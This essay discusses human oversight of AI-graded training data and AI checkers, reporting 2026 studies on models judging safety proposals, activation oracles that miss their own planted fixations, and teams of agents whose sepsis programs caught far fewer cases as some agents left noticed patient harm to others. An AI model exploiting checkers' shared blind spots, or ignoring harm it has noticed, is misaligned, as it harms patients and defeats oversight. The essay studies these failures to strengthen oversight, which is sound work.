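With automatic grading, people make a sample of the judgments and a model makes the rest. The pharmacists write a standard for a good answer and grade 2,000 answers themselves. The company adjusts a grading model until its grades match theirs closely enough on answers that weren't used to adjust it, then has it grade the other 198,000. Afterwards the pharmacists recheck 500 of the model's grades, chosen at random, so their contribution is the standard and this audit.

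If they find 10 wrong grades among the 500, they can estimate that about 2 per cent of the model's grades are wrong, or roughly 4,000. A random sample is much worse at finding rare, dangerous errors. Suppose the grader has passed 20 answers that recommend a harmful combination. The chance that the 500 include at least one of them is about 5 per cent. If the pharmacists don't know that the combination is harmful, they could recheck all 198,000 grades and still report no problem.

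### Whether models can judge research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could take over the task of choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a judgment that has no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

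The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Almost all other models did no better than chance.

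With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable. But Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models at practical tasks for AI agents, so this kind of judgment doesn't seem to improve automatically as models get better at other things.

The 77 per cent is also uncertain. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues usually combined one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent. The comparison may also favour the researchers, who could talk to each other and revise their scores, while each model judged alone.

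Some of the models' failures look fixable. The models, like the researchers, had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on pairs that answered different questions. It also improved from 48 to 60 per cent overall when it had more computing time to reason. A company that uses an automatic grader should still take the failure seriously, because the models were given the correct standard and applied a different one.

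The disagreement among the researchers may be more important than the models' scores. Before discussion, they agreed about which proposal was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49 per cent across all the revised scores. Agreement reached 68 per cent only among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, and the test includes only the clearest of those.

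A company can't audit a grader against human samples if the humans agree no more often than chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent somebody didn't know about earlier work. An AI critic could help with both. But more careful reading would not settle the 23 per cent that came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, or the 21 per cent that came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality.

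AI systems do much better when people can use an experiment to determine who was right. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten model faults that existing tests can measure, such as deception. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 people with experience in safety research. The paper warns that these results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that the tests are only proxies for how models behave in use.

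### Checkers that share the author's mistakes

Critique, debate and automatic grading all use one model to check another. This works well only if the checker tends to catch the other model's mistakes. If two pharmacists learned the wrong dose from the same textbook, neither will correct the other. Two copies of a model have far more in common than two pharmacists do, so they are more likely to share errors.

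MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's internal signals. The team built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle was good at detecting the other fixation but often missed its own. The team found the same pattern in 20 models that each had a secret word.

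The researchers planted these fixations, and an oracle differs from a grader that reads finished text. Still, the result is a clear example of a checker that detects other models' faults but misses its own.

Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the medicine model gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong, and a checker misses a fifth of the errors it has a fair chance of noticing. In the second row of the table, half the errors come from misconceptions that every checker shares, so no checker notices them.

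| Type of error | Wrong answers with no checker | After one checker | After two checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers share none of the author's misconceptions | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Checkers share the misconceptions behind half the errors | 10% | 6% | 5.2% |

In the second row, the second checker is almost useless, although it agrees with the first about nearly every answer. The company could easily take that agreement as a sign that the answers are right.

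Using models from different developers should help, though they probably learned from many of the same texts. People can share misconceptions too, especially if they trained in the same profession. The company could test its checkers by planting known errors, but it can't plant an error that nobody there recognises as one. To catch those errors, it needs outside evidence, such as laboratory results or reports from patients who became ill.

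### Teams of agents and a named safety lead

Dividing work among several agents can also leave gaps in the checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so no program could meet both goals on the test records.

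In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts, one for each coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on another task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

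The agents in teams tested the complete program less often. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it, and some treated the problem as another agent's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it reduced this gap to 4 points. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that more testing would have closed the gap. The link was much weaker on the news task.

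Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. Making one coder the safety lead helped much more. The lead was responsible for the complete program and could change any part of it. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. The document seems to have worked differently from the lead. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but apparently made them more cautious in writing their own parts.

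In a third task, teams wrote business proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With one older model, adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' proposals above the single agent's on a scale of ethical compliance. A Claude model scored the proposals, and Srinivasan and colleagues also used one to classify the agents' behaviour on the other tasks. All the agents were Claude models too, so a shared blind spot could have affected both the scores and the classifications. The sepsis scores are more reliable evidence because they came from patient records.

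This supports naming an owner for an important judgment, provided the owner has the power to act on it. Telling each coder that they were responsible for everything is like a company making safety everybody's job. The safety lead, by contrast, had one clear task and permission to rewrite other agents' code. A loan officer who has four minutes per file is nominally responsible for the decision but has little power over it.

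The finding may not apply to people. Naming an agent as safety lead probably works by changing its instructions, which it follows closely. A human owner, unlike an agent, is afraid of losing their job if patients die, which could make them more careful or more inclined to hide a problem that would delay a release. A human owner also gets tired and has to argue with senior colleagues. And the sepsis lead could find faults by running the program on patient data, which isn't an option for someone who owns a judgment that nobody can test.

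### Three rules for training a model

Developers could borrow three rules for overseeing AI from those for jointly made works. The argument for them is by analogy, and no experiments directly support it.

Developers could label each training judgment with its origin, much as a copyright applicant separates human from AI material. The medicine company would mark 2,000 grades as the pharmacists' and 198,000 as the model's. If the company later discovered that the grader had favoured confident answers about children's doses, it could find and replace the affected grades. The Linux kernel's developers wanted to use the Assisted-by tag similarly, to trace faults to a particular model.

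Software can easily add such a label when a person or a model makes a judgment alone. Mixed cases are harder. If a pharmacist sees the model's grade before confirming it, the confirmed grade is not independent, so "human after seeing AI" needs its own label. Even that label would not show how the pharmacists' standard was developed. If a model drafted the standard and the pharmacists approved it with minor changes, 2,000 apparently human grades would be based on the model's criteria for a good answer.

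The "human" label means little if it shows only that a person clicked a button. A contractor paid per answer may ask a chatbot for the grade and submit it as their own. The company could compare some contractors' grades with ones made under supervision, but that would cost more than adding the label.

The statement on AI use in *TASTE* is a good example of a more informative label. According to it, researchers judged the proposals, while models wrote and filtered them and classified the researchers' disagreements. A reader can see that the preferences behind the right answers came from people, and that the percentages given for each reason the researchers disagreed depend partly on a model's classifications.

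A second useful rule would require developers to state which checks no human made, much as Tian and Narayanan's scale does for mathematical proofs. The medicine company would have to disclose that no pharmacist had seen 197,500 of the 200,000 answers. The company should also identify the kinds of check that no human made on any answer. If no human compared the answers about pregnancy with current medical advice, a hospital would want to know that far more than the total number of unseen answers.

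Publicly listing the areas no human has checked could make an honest developer look worse than a silent one, so regulators or customers would have to assume that no human had checked when a developer publishes no statement. The list might also help people who want to misuse the model, so the most sensitive parts may have to go only to an auditor.

The rule would work better if it required the company to name the unchecked step whose failure would do the most harm. Choosing that step takes thought, and a critic can dispute the choice. Without this requirement, a company could write "humans did not review every output" in every report, which would be uninformative because it is true of almost any large model.

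Finally, a named person could be responsible for each consequential judgment. This extends Ye's checkpoints from peer review and the news to the training of models. At the medicine company, one person might be responsible for the standard for a good answer, another for the decision that the grader was accurate enough, and a third for the decision to release the model. In filling in the names, the team could discover that nobody had made one of these decisions. For example, it may have adopted a grader because an earlier project used it, without anyone considering whether it suited questions about medicines.

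Naming owners is easy, but they also need time to investigate and the power to delay a release, and delays can cost a company a lot. Without that power, they are likely to become moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for failures they had little control over. Assigning owners to everything would not help either, because a manager who owns forty judgments will probably sign them all without examining each one carefully.

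An outsider could test whether ownership is real by asking the owner which result would have made them refuse. If the owner of the grader can't name an error rate that would have been too high, they probably didn't make a decision. An auditor could also check whether any owner had refused anything over a year, and what happened to them afterwards.

### Whether it matters who does the checking

Someone might reply that only reliability matters. If AI checkers catch more errors than the pharmacists, patients are safer with the AI checkers, and the human share of the checking makes no difference to them. On this view, labels and named owners record something nobody needs to know, and compulsory human checks may do harm by using money that could have been spent on better tests.

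This is right when the result can be measured reliably without human approval. The clearest case is formal proof, once people have confirmed that the formal theorem is the one they intended. Similarly, if a simple, well-tested program can recalculate every weight-based dose, having a pharmacist repeat the arithmetic adds very little.

The reply is much weaker when a model is measured against people's judgments. Baig and colleagues can call a model 60 per cent accurate only because researchers supplied the preferences. If a developer replaced those researchers with a model, the score might rise because it would now measure how well one model agrees with another. The developer would need to know which judgments were human to distinguish this from closer agreement with people.

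Shared errors cause the same problem. In the invented example of the two checkers, about 5 per cent of the answers were still wrong even though the checkers almost always agreed. The human share is useful here as a rough guide to how many of the checks were independent of the model that wrote the answers. It is only rough because an AI checker built differently may be more independent than a pharmacist who has just read the model's explanation.

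People also disagree about what a reliable system should do. In the sepsis task, no program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal, so someone had to decide how much to spend to catch one more case. Srinivasan and colleagues treated the single agent's choice as the target. That is reasonable for comparing agents, but a hospital has no particular reason to accept that choice, and more testing can't show what the right trade-off is.

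The medicine company faces a similar decision about how strongly to warn patients of rare side effects. Strong warnings may frighten some people into giving up a drug they need, while weak ones leave others unprepared. A grader can apply either policy consistently to 198,000 answers. Someone accountable to patients should choose the policy. The company could give its pharmacists some time for this by no longer asking them to recheck arithmetic.
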